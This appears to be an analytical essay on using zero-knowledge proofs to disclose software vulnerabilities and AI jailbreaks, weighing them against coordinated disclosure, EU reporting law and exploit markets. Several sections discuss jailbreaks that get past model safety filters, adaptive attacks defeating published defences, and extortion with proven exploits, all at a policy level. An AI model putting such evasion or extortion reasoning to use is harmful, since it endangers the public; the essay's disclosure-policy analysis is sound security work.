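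Peng and colleagues didn't test a defence based only on the knowledge that a jailbreak existed. Their method probably couldn't work from that alone, because it needs an example to imitate, and a zero-knowledge proof doesn't reveal one. An example would be just as useful to an attacker, who could use the same method to produce variations until one got past the filter.

The researchers probably got better results than a developer would against real attackers, because they chose the altered attacks in advance. A real attacker can study the new filter and respond to it. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

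Developers have adopted the approach anyway. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it would respond to newly discovered jailbreaks by generating similar ones and training a new filter on them. OpenAI said in September 2025 that AISI had sent it more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led it to train filters against particular kinds of attack. Developers can believe AISI without a proof, and they can ask its experts questions.

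Some defences don't need an example of the attack. Sharma and colleagues trained Anthropic's filters mostly on artificial conversations generated from a written list of what is and isn't allowed. In their automated tests, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. A developer could respond to a proof by expanding such a list or making the filters stricter, but it wouldn't know whether the hidden attack would still get through. Stricter filters also block more legitimate requests, such as those from biologists.

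A finder can test an exploit for OpenSSL on her own machine, but she can't test a jailbreak on a hosted model without sending it to the company that runs the model. If the company keeps records, the attack is probably already in them. From the statement, the company would learn which model version to check and what kind of reply to look for, and it could use the published judge to search its stored conversations.

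Peng and colleagues similarly assume that a developer can recognise harmful replies after sending them, even if it can't do so in time to block them. In practice, the developer would have to search a vast number of conversations. It may have deleted the relevant ones or promised some customers not to keep any, and the judge would flag many unrelated conversations. But if the search worked, the developer would get the example it needed because of a proof that was supposed to hide it. A finder who hoped to sell her jailbreak might then lose her bargaining position. Searching conversations doesn't help with open-weight models, because she can run those privately.

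### How people report jailbreaks now

Researchers who find flaws in AI systems have fewer established practices to follow than those who find flaws in software. Hall and colleagues note that disclosure practices for AI are still developing and that unclear, inconsistent policies put researchers at risk. A company may regard a jailbreak as a violation of its terms of use and close the account of the person who reported it.

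The main developers handle jailbreaks differently. Anthropic has run bounties on HackerOne for people it selects, and in May 2025 it offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak. OpenAI also selected the participants in its bounty for biological and chemical risks, and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement covering their prompts, the model's replies and their findings. This agreement would presumably forbid even a zero-knowledge proof, since the existence of the jailbreak is itself a finding. OpenAI's wider safety bounty, which opened in March 2026, excludes ordinary jailbreaks, which OpenAI handles through private programmes of this kind. Under the AI bounty rules it published in October 2025, Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks and asks people to report them through the feedback tools in its products.

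A company that buys jailbreaks under a confidentiality agreement learns what it needs to fix its own model, but the public and competitors whose models have the same flaw may never hear of the problem.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws, similar to a software bug report, that specifies the system and its version and explains how to reproduce the problem. It also proposes that developers accept reports about a wide range of flaws and promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules. Because jailbreaks can transfer between models, it proposes a coordination centre that would pass each report to every developer the flaw might affect.

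Some coordination between AI companies on jailbreaks already exists. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, which has coordinated software disclosures for decades, published a notice about two jailbreaks that affected services from several companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and threats. But the agreement covers only members, and outsiders can't use it to report a jailbreak. A researcher whose attack works on six companies' models may still have to contact each company separately and follow six sets of rules, and nobody is responsible for arranging a common embargo.

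A public proof would reach all six at once but give none of them an example to train on. The centre that Longpre and colleagues propose could send them the example privately, but it would then hold working attacks on many services, making it an attractive target for thieves.

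## Can a proof be made to disclose less?

A finder can limit who checks her proof, prove a vaguer statement, or withhold her name. She can also publish a commitment instead of a proof. Researchers developed most of these techniques for digital signatures and electronic voting, and hardly anyone has tried them on exploits.

### Proofs that convince only the vendor

If a finder privately sends a vendor an ordinary proof, an employee can forward it to a journalist or an exploit broker, who can check it too. A designated-verifier proof convinces only one chosen party. Jakobsson, Sako and Impagliazzo (1996), in *Designated Verifier Proofs and Their Applications*, achieve this by weakening the statement being proved. For an exploit, the finder would prove that either she has an exploit or she knows the vendor's secret key. The vendor knows that nobody else has its key, so it concludes that the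 exploit is real. Outsiders can't conclude this, because the vendor could have used its key to make the same proof without an exploit.

In the publishable version of Schnorr's protocol, a hash determines the challenge, so the prover can't choose it. Jakobsson and colleagues add a random number w to the hash. The prover first commits to w by publishing g^w · y^s, where s is another random number and y = g^k is the vendor's public key. Only the vendor can change w later, because it knows k. With g = 2 and k = 3, for example, y is 8. The number 128 equals both 2^1 · 8^2 and 2^4 · 8^1, so the vendor can open the commitment 128 as w = 1 or as w = 4. In practice the numbers are so large that only someone who knows k can find a second way to open a commitment. A vendor that picks w after seeing the hash controls the challenge and can build a fake conversation backwards, as the simulator does.

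Live proofs, such as Cheesecloth's, offer some of the same protection, because the vendor could have invented the transcript afterwards. But Jakobsson and colleagues warn that an ordinary live proof can also convince a hidden outsider if she and the official verifier choose the challenges together so that neither controls them. Their own method prevents this.

The method also extends to several verifiers, which would suit a jailbreak that works on six companies' models. The finder multiplies the six public keys together and uses the product as y. The companies could forge the proof only if all six acted together. Each company knows that it didn't take part in a forgery, so the proof convinces it, but outsiders can't rule out that the six colluded.

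The protection fails if a vendor can show outsiders that it doesn't know its own secret key, for example because one of them holds part of it. The finder can prevent this by making the vendor prove that it knows the key before she sends anything. The protection also fails against an eavesdropper who copies the proof on its way to the vendor, since the eavesdropper knows the vendor didn't make it. *Efficient Designated Verifier Signatures* (Saeednia, Kremer and Markowitch, 2003) describes a signature that only the intended recipient can check.

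None of this hides anything from the vendor, which still reads the whole statement and can repeat it to anyone. Jakobsson and colleagues assume that outsiders won't take the verifier's word. But a vendor has little reason to invent a serious flaw in its own product, so people would probably believe it. The PHP leak also showed that a claim without evidence can prompt people to search for the flaw.

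A finder who uses such a proof also can't show it to the public to put pressure on the vendor, so it is more useful for negotiating a bounty than for warning users. Cuéllar and colleagues suggest giving a proof to a coordinator, a trusted organisation that steps in when a vendor doesn't respond. Coordinators normally receive the exploit to check it, but with a proof they could confirm that it works without having a copy that someone could steal. If the coordinator then warned the public, people would have to trust it.

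### Hiding the target in a list

Cramer, Damgård and Schoenmakers (1994), in *Proofs of Partial Knowledge and Simplified Design of Witness Hiding Protocols*, showed how to prove knowledge of at least one secret on a list without revealing which. Suppose a finder lists products A, B and C but has an exploit only for B. The proof for each product works like Schnorr's protocol, with an opening message, a challenge and an answer. For simplicity, the challenges in this example are numbers modulo 11.

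1. For A and C, the finder runs the simulator. She picks the challenges herself, say 4 and 9, and works backwards to conversations that pass the check. For B, she prepares an honest opening message.
2. She sends all three opening messages, and the verifier replies with a single random number, say 7.
3. The three challenges must add up to 7. She has already used 4 and 9, so the challenge for B has to be 5, because 4 + 5 + 9 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11.
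4. She uses her exploit to answer that challenge. The verifier checks all three conversations and the sum.

The finder can choose all the challenges except one, so she needs at least one real exploit. The verifier sees three valid conversations with random challenges and can't tell which ones she simulated. The method also works for larger numbers, so someone with exploits for 30 of 100 listed products could prove that she has at least 30.

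The amount of data grows with the length of the list. If each product needed a proof like the one for the Addis Ababa lock exercise, a list of 100 products would take about 30 GB and 38 minutes. *Compressing Proofs of k-Out-Of-n Partial Knowledge* (Attema, Cramer and Fehr, 2020) addresses how to make such proofs smaller. Some newer designs send only about as much data as the largest single product requires, but both sides must still do the computation for every product.

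The table shows how much a list hides if readers consider every product on it equally likely to be the vulnerable one. The last column uses the figures from the earlier stopping model, in which a searcher spends $2,000 a week, takes ten weeks on average to find a flaw in the right product, and values the flaw at $100,000. The column also assumes that she divides her time evenly among the products.

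| Products on the list | Uncertainty about the target | Vendors alarmed without cause | Average cost of finding the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 | $20,000 |
| 5 | 2.3 bits | 4 | $100,000 |
| 20 | 4.3 bits | 19 | $400,000 |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 99 | $2 million |

With these figures, the searcher only breaks even on a list of five. If AI reduced her costs to $100 a week, she would break even on a list of 100.

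The 6.6 bits are also a maximum. If readers already gave a 50% chance to one notoriously buggy product and divided the other 50% evenly among the rest, the list would leave only 4.3 bits of uncertainty. The other fields of the statement can reduce the uncertainty too. If 60 of the products couldn't do anything harmful within the published step limit, readers could rule them out.

The list also makes defenders' work harder. A vendor that searches its code and finds nothing can't tell whether its product is safe or it missed the flaw. Few users would stop using a product over a 1% chance that it is the vulnerable one.

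The finder can tell the affected vendor privately. The public list then shows little except that she has an exploit for something, which may be all she wants if she is trying to demonstrate her abilities.

### Padding the run and broadening the predicate

Green and colleagues say that their system proves 216 instructions a second and needs 119 KB for each. At those rates, padding a run with 1,000 extra steps to hide its length would add about five seconds and 119 MB. If all finders padded their runs to the same standard lengths, such as powers of two, the extra time and data would be modest. Five of the nine lock exercises would then have the same published length, 8,192 steps. Addis Ababa would need about 50% more steps. Heartbleed would go from 1.3 million steps to 2.1 million, and its proving time would rise from about 24 hours to about 38.

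Even a padded limit rules out some code, unless the finder sets it high enough to reach every part of the program.

Padding a lock exploit does defenders almost no harm, because the lock's owner doesn't care whether the attack takes 5,000 steps or 8,000. But Google's published limits on qubits and gates were themselves the warning, and doubling them would have made the attack look much less urgent.

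A broad predicate can hide the class of flaw. Cheesecloth has separate extensions for detecting memory errors and data leaks, but both set the same flag when they find one. In principle, a finder could switch on both and prove only that the flag was set. The circuit would be larger, and she would have to mark many kinds of data as sensitive, because marking only the password would reveal the leak. Her warning would also be weaker, because even a harmless memory error would satisfy the predicate.

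A predicate that specifies only the exploit's effect, such as control of the program counter, hides the class of flaw without weakening the warning. But it also hides the class from the vendor, which could have used it to search for the flaw. The finder could avoid this by publishing the broad statement and sending the vendor a designated-verifier proof of a narrower one.

### Anonymous provers

A finder who publishes the proof file anonymously needs the proof more than Google did, because few people would believe a stranger's unsupported claim. But if the checking software has bugs like the ones Trail of Bits found in Google's, readers can't rely on the prover's reputation instead.

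Cramer and colleagues point out that their method can also show that someone belongs to a group. A finder could prove that she has an exploit and that she knows the secret key of one of 20 listed researchers. Readers would learn that a recognised expert made the claim, but not which one. Anyone willing to use threats to get the exploit, the danger Gidney described, would have to consider all 20 researchers. This gives the finder some protection but puts the other 19 in danger.

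If the finder stays anonymous, nobody can hold her responsible. Users can't check whether she told the vendor first, and nobody can penalise her for breaking a promise not to sell the exploit. She can solve part of this by including a new public key with the proof. The vendor can then send her encrypted messages, and she can sign her replies. If she wants credit later, she can also include a commitment to her name.

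Criminals could use the same tools to sell exploits. Green and colleagues argue that proofs would only make exploit markets more trustworthy and easier to monitor. But anonymous sellers seem unlikely to make monitoring easier, and a more trustworthy market would presumably attract more buyers.

### Commitments that the finder opens later

Publishing a hash of the exploit, or of a report about it, discloses the least. The hash takes a fraction of a second to compute, and the finder doesn't have to name a target. When she later publishes the document, anyone can hash it and confirm that she had it on the day the hash appeared. Until then, nobody can tell from the hash whether the attack works or even exists.

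Anthropic has done this on a large scale. When it announced its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found with the model had no patch yet. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) includes hashes of some of the reports and exploits, and a promise to release each document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maintainers.

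Readers can't learn anything about the flaws from the hashes, but they can from the surrounding text. It names FreeBSD and Linux as targets. It also describes a flaw in an unnamed virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps a cloud provider's customers apart when they share a computer. According to Carlini and colleagues, the monitor is written in a memory-safe language, the flaw is in an operation that bypasses the language's protections, and a malicious customer can exploit it to write into the host's memory. Someone looking for the flaw could list the monitors that fit this description and check their unsafe operations. Anthropic later disclosed a similar flaw in Firecracker, a monitor written in Rust, though it may not be the same one.

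The post also describes the method, which was to ask the model to find a vulnerability in a program and have each copy focus on a different file. A thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost less than $20,000. Unlike a proof, the post gives anyone with a comparable model reason to think that their own methods are good enough to find vulnerabilities.

In May, Anthropic opened a public ledger of its findings. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quoted its count at the time, 1,596 vulnerabilities reported in 281 open-source projects. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 in 680 projects, and to its knowledge 629 had patches. The ledger had 7,349 entries, each of which reveals more as disclosure proceeds:

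| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the maintainer | The hash and the date of the commitment |
| After the report | Also the status, the severity and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the finding's identifier, the project and the class of flaw |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the hashed document normally includes the flaw's location, the steps to reproduce it, and a separate hash of the demonstration exploit. Anthropic can therefore publish the document while withholding the exploit, and still prove later that the exploit is the original one.

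Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that a hash reveals nothing about the contents of a file, which could even be empty. Honest mistakes are a more realistic worry. Of the 6,376 findings that outside security firms had reviewed by November, 367 were invalid. A zero-knowledge proof with a good predicate would have exposed these mistakes, but if every ledger entry took as long to prove as Heartbleed, one machine would need about 20 years to prove them all.

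The dates are also less reliable than they look, because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the hash. An outsider can be sure only that the document existed by the time the hash became public. A finder who wants to prove priority should post the hash immediately, preferably somewhere she doesn't control.

Someone could also commit to 100 guesses and open only the correct one. Anthropic addresses this by never removing a hash and marking the commitments it withdraws. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) counted 245 withdrawn entries and 202 fixed ones in August, and questioned Anthropic's claims about accuracy. His employer, VulnCheck, sells information about vulnerabilities. The comparison is also somewhat unfair, because Anthropic withdraws an entry whenever an edit gives the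 document a new hash, even if the flaw is real.

A commitment is of little use if the finder doesn't open it. VulnCheck pointed out in June that 168 findings would pass the 90-day mark within a month. According to Garrity, Anthropic didn't update the ledger between 22 May and late August, so those entries stayed sealed there in the meantime. He also found 18 flaws that had been fixed before Anthropic reported them.

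Users of the 680 projects can't use any of these hashes to protect themselves. The maintainers can fix the flaws because Anthropic sends them the details privately, as in ordinary coordinated disclosure. The ledger is still useful because it lets the public check Anthropic's claims later.

### Users and searchers need the same details

Suppose a business would disconnect a smart lock if it thought the lock had at least a 20% chance of being vulnerable. A finder who wants to persuade the business to disconnect it can list at most five products. In the example above, the searcher breaks even on a list of five and profits from any shorter one. A longer list would discourage her, but the business would leave the lock connected.

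The same conflict arises with the version, the configuration and the effect of the attack. The finder can give the vendor these details privately, but she can't warn millions of users without also informing the attackers among them.

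## When does a proof serve users better than coordinated disclosure?

A public proof helps attackers as well as users, so a finder should publish one only if users would be worse off without it. The usual alternative is coordinated disclosure, in which most users hear about the flaw when the patch comes out. How well that works depends on who reports the flaw and who has to fix it.

### How well deadlines work

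Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw, plus a 14-day extension if they promise a patch within it. It publishes the details 30 days after a timely patch, or at the deadline if there isn't one. As of July 2025, the tally on its policy page (Google Project Zero, 2019) covered 1,927 flaws reported since February 2015. Vendors fixed 1,629 (85%) within 90 days and another 238 (12%) during the extension. Project Zero published the other 60, about 3%, while users still had no patch.

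Most finders are unlikely to get results this good. The tally covers only reports marked "New" or "Fixed", so it seems to leave out flaws that vendors refused to fix. Project Zero also has unusual influence, and it acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that came without a deadline.

Still, deadlines seem to help. For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to publish. Many flaws took over six months to fix, and some were never fixed. Under Project Zero's deadlines, one vendor became 40% faster over seven years and another doubled the frequency of its security updates.

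Some companies don't care about a reported flaw, play it down to avoid paying, or threaten the researcher with legal action, according to SC Media's *DARPA moves forward in quest for zero-knowledge proofs for vulnerability disclosure*. In 2008 the Massachusetts Bay Transportation Authority sued three MIT students who planned to present flaws in its fare cards at a conference, and a judge blocked the talk. The students had sent the agency a confidential report, which the agency made public by attaching it to its court filing. One of the students, Alessandro Chiesa, later co-wrote *SNARKs for C*, about proving that a C program ran correctly. Josh Baron, who managed DARPA's SIEVE programme, told SC Media that the paper had helped to inspire the programme's work.

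### More reports than maintainers can fix

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records of reported flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's programme have 120 days to fix a flaw, and the median time to a fix had always been shorter than that. In the latest quarter it reached 148 days, although this figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixes.

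The share of flaws that get fixed depends heavily on how the reports arrive:

| Source of the reports | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| OSS-Fuzz, automated testing built into projects' own workflow, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| syzbot, automated testing of the Linux kernel, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by a security firm | 1,871 | 25% |
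| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |

The flaws differ in severity and age, and some of Anthropic's reports were still recent, so the difference can't be due entirely to the method of reporting. The syzbot reports date from 2019 to 2023, which suggests that maintainers were struggling with bulk reports before AI systems began sending them.

Zero-knowledge proofs could help maintainers discard false reports, but maintainers would still need the details of the real ones. In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro (2026) expect the bottleneck to be maintainers' time to review and release patches. Reports that include tests and a proposed patch therefore become more valuable. A proof without details would leave an overworked maintainer with more to do than an ordinary report would.

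### Could a proof satisfy the law?

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws since 11 September 2026. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the website they use. A report goes to a national incident response team, which forwards it to teams in other countries where the product is available. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, normally gets a copy immediately.

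The law's text on EUR-Lex specifies three reports, and the information they require can be compared with what a proof discloses:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer must report | Is it in a proof's statement? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours after learning of the attacks | That attackers are exploiting a flaw, and where in the EU the product is available, if known | No, but the report needs no technical details |
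| 72 hours after learning of them | General information about the product, the exploit and the flaw, and any protective measures | Partly |
| 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | A description of the flaw, its severity and impact, and details of the fix | Mostly not |

A manufacturer that knew only what was in a proof could therefore write most of the first two reports, but not the third. The cryptographic part would add little, because the law doesn't require manufacturers to prove that the flaw exists.

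Even a flawless proof from a finder wouldn't normally trigger the manufacturer's duty to report either. Springlex's *Article 14 Reporting obligations of manufacturers* gives the legal definition of an actively exploited vulnerability, which requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it without the system owner's permission. A researcher who runs an exploit in her own emulator provides no such evidence.

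The Act does contain something similar to a notice without details. In exceptional cases, according to the supplementary regulation reproduced by Springlex (2026), ENISA is at first told only that a manufacturer has reported a flaw and that there are security grounds for withholding the full report, along with general information about the product and the general nature of the exploit. The national team that received the report still has the full version.

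From December 2027, manufacturers that find a flaw in someone else's component must also tell its maintainer. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of official guidance, they needn't do so if they can confirm that the maintainer already knows about the flaw. A public proof would be a poor excuse for not telling the maintainer, who couldn't tell whether it was about the same flaw. Manufacturers must also share any fix they have developed for the component.

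Finders have no duty to report under these rules, but they may voluntarily report any vulnerability to a national team or ENISA, which must keep the information confidential. The law's article on voluntary reports doesn't specify how much technical detail to include, so a finder could presumably submit a proof. Help Net Security says the reporting website will accept voluntary reports only in a later phase, and the national teams may deal with mandatory reports first.

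### Five ways to disclose an attack

A finder who has a working exploit has five main options:

| Option | What the vendor learns | What users learn | What attackers learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Private report with a deadline | Everything, immediately | That there is a flaw, when the patch comes out; the details later or at the deadline | The same as users, plus whatever they can work out from the patch |
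| Private proof | The statement, immediately | Nothing until the vendor acts | Nothing unless someone leaks it |
| Public proof | The statement, immediately | The statement, immediately | The statement, immediately |
| Full publication | Everything, immediately | Everything, immediately | Everything, immediately |

Keeping a flaw secret avoids helping new attackers, but it doesn't stop those who already know how to exploit it. Lbath and colleagues cite a study in which attackers exploited flaws for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

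Public proofs can also accompany a private report, so that the vendor gets the exploit while users get a warning. Whether the warning helps depends on how many users can do something about it. Let P₀ be the chance that an attacker gets the exploit before a patch arrives if there is no public proof, and P₁ the chance if there is one. Suppose a share f of users protect themselves as soon as they read the proof, for example by disconnecting the product. If the harm is proportional to the number of users still exposed, the proof reduces it when

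(1 − f) · P₁ < P₀, or f > 1 − P₀/P₁

The table uses RAND's estimate that outsiders find 5.7% of hidden exploits each year, and assumes the proof makes them find the exploit twice or ten times as fast. The vendor works at the same speed with or without the proof, because it has the private report.

| Time until users are safe | Effect of the proof | P₀ | P₁ | Share of users who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
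| 90 days | Twice as fast | 1.4% | 2.9% | 50% |
| 90 days | Ten times as fast | 1.4% | 13.5% | 89% |
| Ten years | Twice as fast | 44% | 69% | 36% |
| Ten years | Ten times as fast | 44% | 99.7% | 55% |
| Any, if attackers already have the exploit | None | 100% | 100% | Any at all |

If a patch is three months away, at least half of all users would have to react to a proof for it to serve users better than coordinated disclosure, and few warnings get that response. The case for a proof gets stronger the longer users would have to wait for a patch, because attackers would probably find the flaw eventually anyway. The calculation is somewhat too favourable to proofs, since it ignores what users lose by giving up a product and the extra harm attackers can do if they find the flaw early.

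### A responsive vendor

A proof is useful here mainly for agreeing on a reward before the finder hands over the exploit. She can also use it to show that her report deserves attention when hundreds of others are waiting.

But an ordinary report with a working exploit also gets the vendor's attention, and the vendor can start on the patch that day. In 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, Chrome's developers took a median of 36 to 45 days to fix bugs reported by outsiders, and 16 to 26 days when the report named an AI system as the finder. Two weeks of bargaining over a proof would add considerably to that time. A public proof would be worse, since few users would stop using their browser for the month or so before a patch arrived.

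### A vendor that denies the flaw

When the finder says users are in danger and the vendor says they aren't, a proof can show who is right. If the finder has already given the vendor a full report, the vendor can start work on a patch as soon as it changes its mind, while attackers have only the statement. This is the most promising use of a public proof, if the predicate shows real harm on the product as sold. If it shows only a memory error, the vendor can reply that the error is harmless, and users can't examine the exploit to check.

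Few users could judge the proof either. Baron told SC Media that laypeople were usually extremely sceptical that a project like his was possible. Most users would rely on experts who had checked the proof. But an expert could also vouch for the flaw without any cryptography after seeing the exploit in confidence, as watchTowr did for the PHP flaws. A proof is better if the finder doesn't trust the expert with the exploit, or if users suspect that the expert is on the finder's side.

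Project Zero publishes the technical details when a vendor says it won't fix a flaw, on the grounds that a harmless bug needs no secrecy. The details give other people enough information to defend themselves, which a proof wouldn't. Project Zero says it rarely disagrees with vendors about whether a flaw needs fixing, but a less well-known finder probably does so more often.

### Unmaintained software

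A disclosure deadline doesn't help users if nobody is left to meet it. EU rules require manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities only during a product's support period, which is at least five years unless the product is likely to be used for less time. The duty to report attacks continues afterwards, according to Addleshaw Goddard. Manufacturers must also inform affected users of such attacks, according to EUR-Lex. But once support ends, nobody has to mention a serious flaw until attackers exploit it, and a public proof could warn the device's owners earlier.

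The warning would also stay public for as long as the flaw existed, so attackers would have years to work out the attack. With a ten-year wait, between a third and just over half of users in the example above would have to act on the warning. That might be realistic for a company's servers, but it's unlikely for cheap home cameras whose owners don't read security news.

People who still use unsupported software have already ignored one reason to stop. If they assume that old software has serious flaws, they learn little from the proof. The proof is more likely to persuade them to stop if the software has a good reputation or the predicate describes something alarming, such as a stranger opening their front door.

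Users who can't switch need someone to write an unofficial patch or a filter that blocks the attack, and whoever writes it will need the details. Before publishing anything, the finder could give those details to a national response team or a company willing to do the work.

### A weakness in a widely used standard

A flaw in a standard can affect thousands of products, and their makers can't all share a secret for long. Google Project Zero generally refuses to pass its reports on to third parties, because it has seen this lead to leaks and slower patches. When it did allow extra time for Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in the design of many processors, 216 days passed between its report and publication. Replacing a cryptographic standard can take many years. A public proof lets all these organisations learn at once how urgent the replacement is and start work on it without seeing the attack.

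The method has to stay secret until systems have switched to a replacement, but Google's circuits stayed secret for only two months. If attackers could use the hidden method on ordinary computers, a proof might give them years to exploit systems that hadn't switched. Public proofs are therefore much safer for attacks that need a machine nobody has yet.

If vendors can fix the flaw by changing their code, as they could with Kaminsky's DNS flaw, preparing patches privately and releasing them on the same day serves users better than a proof. Even without a proof, an announcement from a well-known research team may be enough to persuade standards bodies.

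### A universal jailbreak

A developer might claim its AI model is safe while a researcher has a jailbreak that makes the model give instructions for a weapon. A public proof would show customers and governments that the claim is wrong without publishing the jailbreak. Other developers whose models might have the same weakness would also learn that the jailbreak exists.

The people in danger aren't mainly the model's users. Someone who might die in an attack can't protect herself by cancelling a subscription, so f is close to zero, and even a little help to attackers makes the warning harmful. A government could restrict the model, but the finder can inform the government privately.

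The developer of a hosted model can update it for everyone at once, and one example of the attack helps the developer far more than a statement that the attack exists. The finder should therefore send the jailbreak to the affected developers first. If they do nothing, a proof might put pressure on them, but because of technical limits she could hardly make one for a closed model without its developer's help.

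EU reporting rules may not apply either. According to Addleshaw Goddard, a web application that people use only through a browser isn't normally a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, while an app they install on their phone is. Many people use chatbots both ways.

### Does a proof help an extortionist?

Green and colleagues claim that their techniques don't meaningfully increase a hacker's power to blackmail anyone. They are right about a criminal who has already stolen data, since he can show the victim a few of the files. They are also right that a proof doesn't make an exploit more powerful.

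Suppose a criminal wants to extort a company using an exploit for its product that he hasn't used yet. He has to convince the company that the threat is real. If he shows it the exploit, the company can fix the flaw and he loses his leverage. He could demonstrate the exploit by attacking someone, but that would be another crime and might leave traces. With a zero-knowledge proof, he could make the threat credible and keep the exploit secret.

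Say the attack would cost the company $1 million, and it thinks 5% of such threats are real. It would pay at most $50,000 to prevent the attack. If the criminal proves he has the exploit, the company would pay up to $1 million. He could take the money and attack anyway. If the company thinks there is only a 30% chance he will keep his word, the amounts fall to $15,000 and $300,000, but the proof still makes the threat 20 times as valuable.

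This is a strong objection to the claim about blackmail, but the danger is limited for now. Nobody has published a practical system for proving exploits on modern phones or PCs at the processor level, and the statement being proved would also give the company clues for its own search for the flaw.

An honest finder's demands can look similar. Green and colleagues propose one use in which a finder asks a company without a bounty programme for a reward and publishes the proof if it refuses. The company could reasonably see this as a threat. Project Zero's deadlines also put pressure on vendors, but a vendor can avoid early publication by fixing the flaw, without paying anything. A finder who wants to use a public proof fairly should likewise make publication depend on the patch, not on payment.

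### Would exploit markets become more trustworthy?

Green and colleagues also argue that proofs would only make exploit markets more trustworthy and easier to monitor. Greater trust is plausible, but it isn't reassuring, because it could bring more real exploits onto the market. Suppose a buyer values a working exploit at $1 million and half the offers from strangers are fake. He would pay a stranger at most $500,000, so anyone with a real exploit who wants $700,000 would refuse to sell. With a proof, the buyer could safely offer more than $700,000, and the seller would accept.

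Established sellers would gain less from a zero-knowledge proof, because buyers already trust them. A seller can also use the proof only to show that an exploit works, not that she hasn't sold it to anyone else. Pesoli and colleagues report that in 2024 the broker Crowdfense offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone exploits, and they explain that such prices are for exclusive, working capability.

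Vendors could also buy exploits with more confidence, which would help users, but they would have to compete on price. Google's bounty programmes paid out a record of just over $17 million in 2025, according to Pesoli and colleagues. At Crowdfense's prices, that would buy two or three iPhone exploits. More trust might therefore lead some sellers to choose buyers who want to use the exploits over vendors.

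The claim about monitoring is weaker. Police and vendors could learn which products were at risk by watching a market where sellers posted their proofs publicly, but sellers have no reason to post them if they can send designated-verifier proofs instead. An undercover officer who received one would know that the exploit was real, but couldn't use the proof to convince a court, since the officer could have forged it.

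### Report first, publish a proof later

The finder can combine these options so that the vendor always has the details before attackers have any clues. For example, she could:

1. Send the vendor a full report with the exploit, and post a hash of it to fix the date. If she wants to negotiate a reward first, she can send a private proof and allow a week for this, but she sends the report at the end of the week either way.
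2. Set a 90-day deadline and, if the product is large enough that its name reveals little, publish a short notice that she has reported something. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* is a model for this.
3. Publish the details 30 days after the patch, if the vendor releases one in time.
4. Publish a zero-knowledge proof about the current version if the deadline passes without a patch, or if the vendor refuses to fix the flaw.
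5. Publish the details once there is a patch, or on a second date that she set at the start.

When a vendor misses the deadline, a researcher following this procedure publishes a proof instead of the details that Project Zero would publish. The vendor would have had the exploit for three months by then, and attackers would still have to find it.

Whether that is an improvement depends on the flaw. Google Project Zero argues that publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers very little, because it usually discloses only one part of an exploit chain, and turning that part into a reliable attack takes substantial work. It adds that opportunistic attackers prefer flaws that need little work, such as mistakes in a program's logic, or complete leaked exploits. A proof is therefore most useful when the finder has a complete attack that anyone could copy. If she has only a single memory error deep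 inside a browser, she may as well publish the details so that defenders can use them.

A vendor may also fear a proof less than publication of the details. Project Zero's deadlines work partly because the vendor knows that the details will be published if it misses them. Nobody has measured whether vendors would hurry as much to avoid a proof that most of their customers can't understand.

The fourth step also works only if finders rarely need it. At Project Zero's rate, it would apply to about 3 in 100 flaws. But Anthropic had reported 4,458 flaws that had no patch by November 2026. If even a quarter of them missed their deadlines, over 1,100 public proofs would appear, many about small projects run by volunteers. Users couldn't abandon so much software at once, and attackers could choose the easiest targets from those proofs.
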